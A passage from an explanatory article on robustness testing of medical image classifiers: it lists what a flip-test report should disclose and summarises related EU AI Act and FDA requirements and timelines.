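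- the classifier's version, its threshold for each finding, and any filter that rejects images;
- the number of patients and images, their diagnoses, sites and scanners, and every exclusion;
- all preprocessing steps in order, with software versions and the point and image size at which each perturbation enters;
- each perturbation's formula and parameter values, and the saved variants or at least the seeds;
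- the readers' qualifications, the number of variants they checked for each finding, and the diagnoses that changed;
- the results of the controls, including perturbations that never reached the model;
- the dated pass criterion and any departure from it;
- flip counts in each direction for every finding, variant and subgroup, with their denominators and intervals;
- the repairs made, the perturbations used in them, and the results on held-back changes.

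The tester should also share the log of scores, with patient identities removed. If privacy rules prevent sharing the images, another laboratory can still check its own implementation using the code and a few public images with their expected pixel values.

### What regulators ask for

Neither the European Union nor the United States specifically requires a flip test. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, perform consistently throughout their life, and be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It sets no numerical limit and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions.

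The article does not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed its obligations. The law firm Cooley reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the obligations will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. The details may still change. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make the medical device rules the main framework for such products.

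The FDA draft is closer to this kind of test. It asks manufacturers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use" where the risk justifies it. An appendix notes that image classifiers may be sensitive to shifts, rotation, changes in light and random noise, especially when an app uses a phone's camera. The FDA issued the draft in January 2025 and has not finalised it. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

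Repairs to a product already on sale can need their own regulatory review. In the United States, a manufacturer can describe planned changes and their tests in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans. A fixed set of variants with a written pass criterion could be one of those tests.
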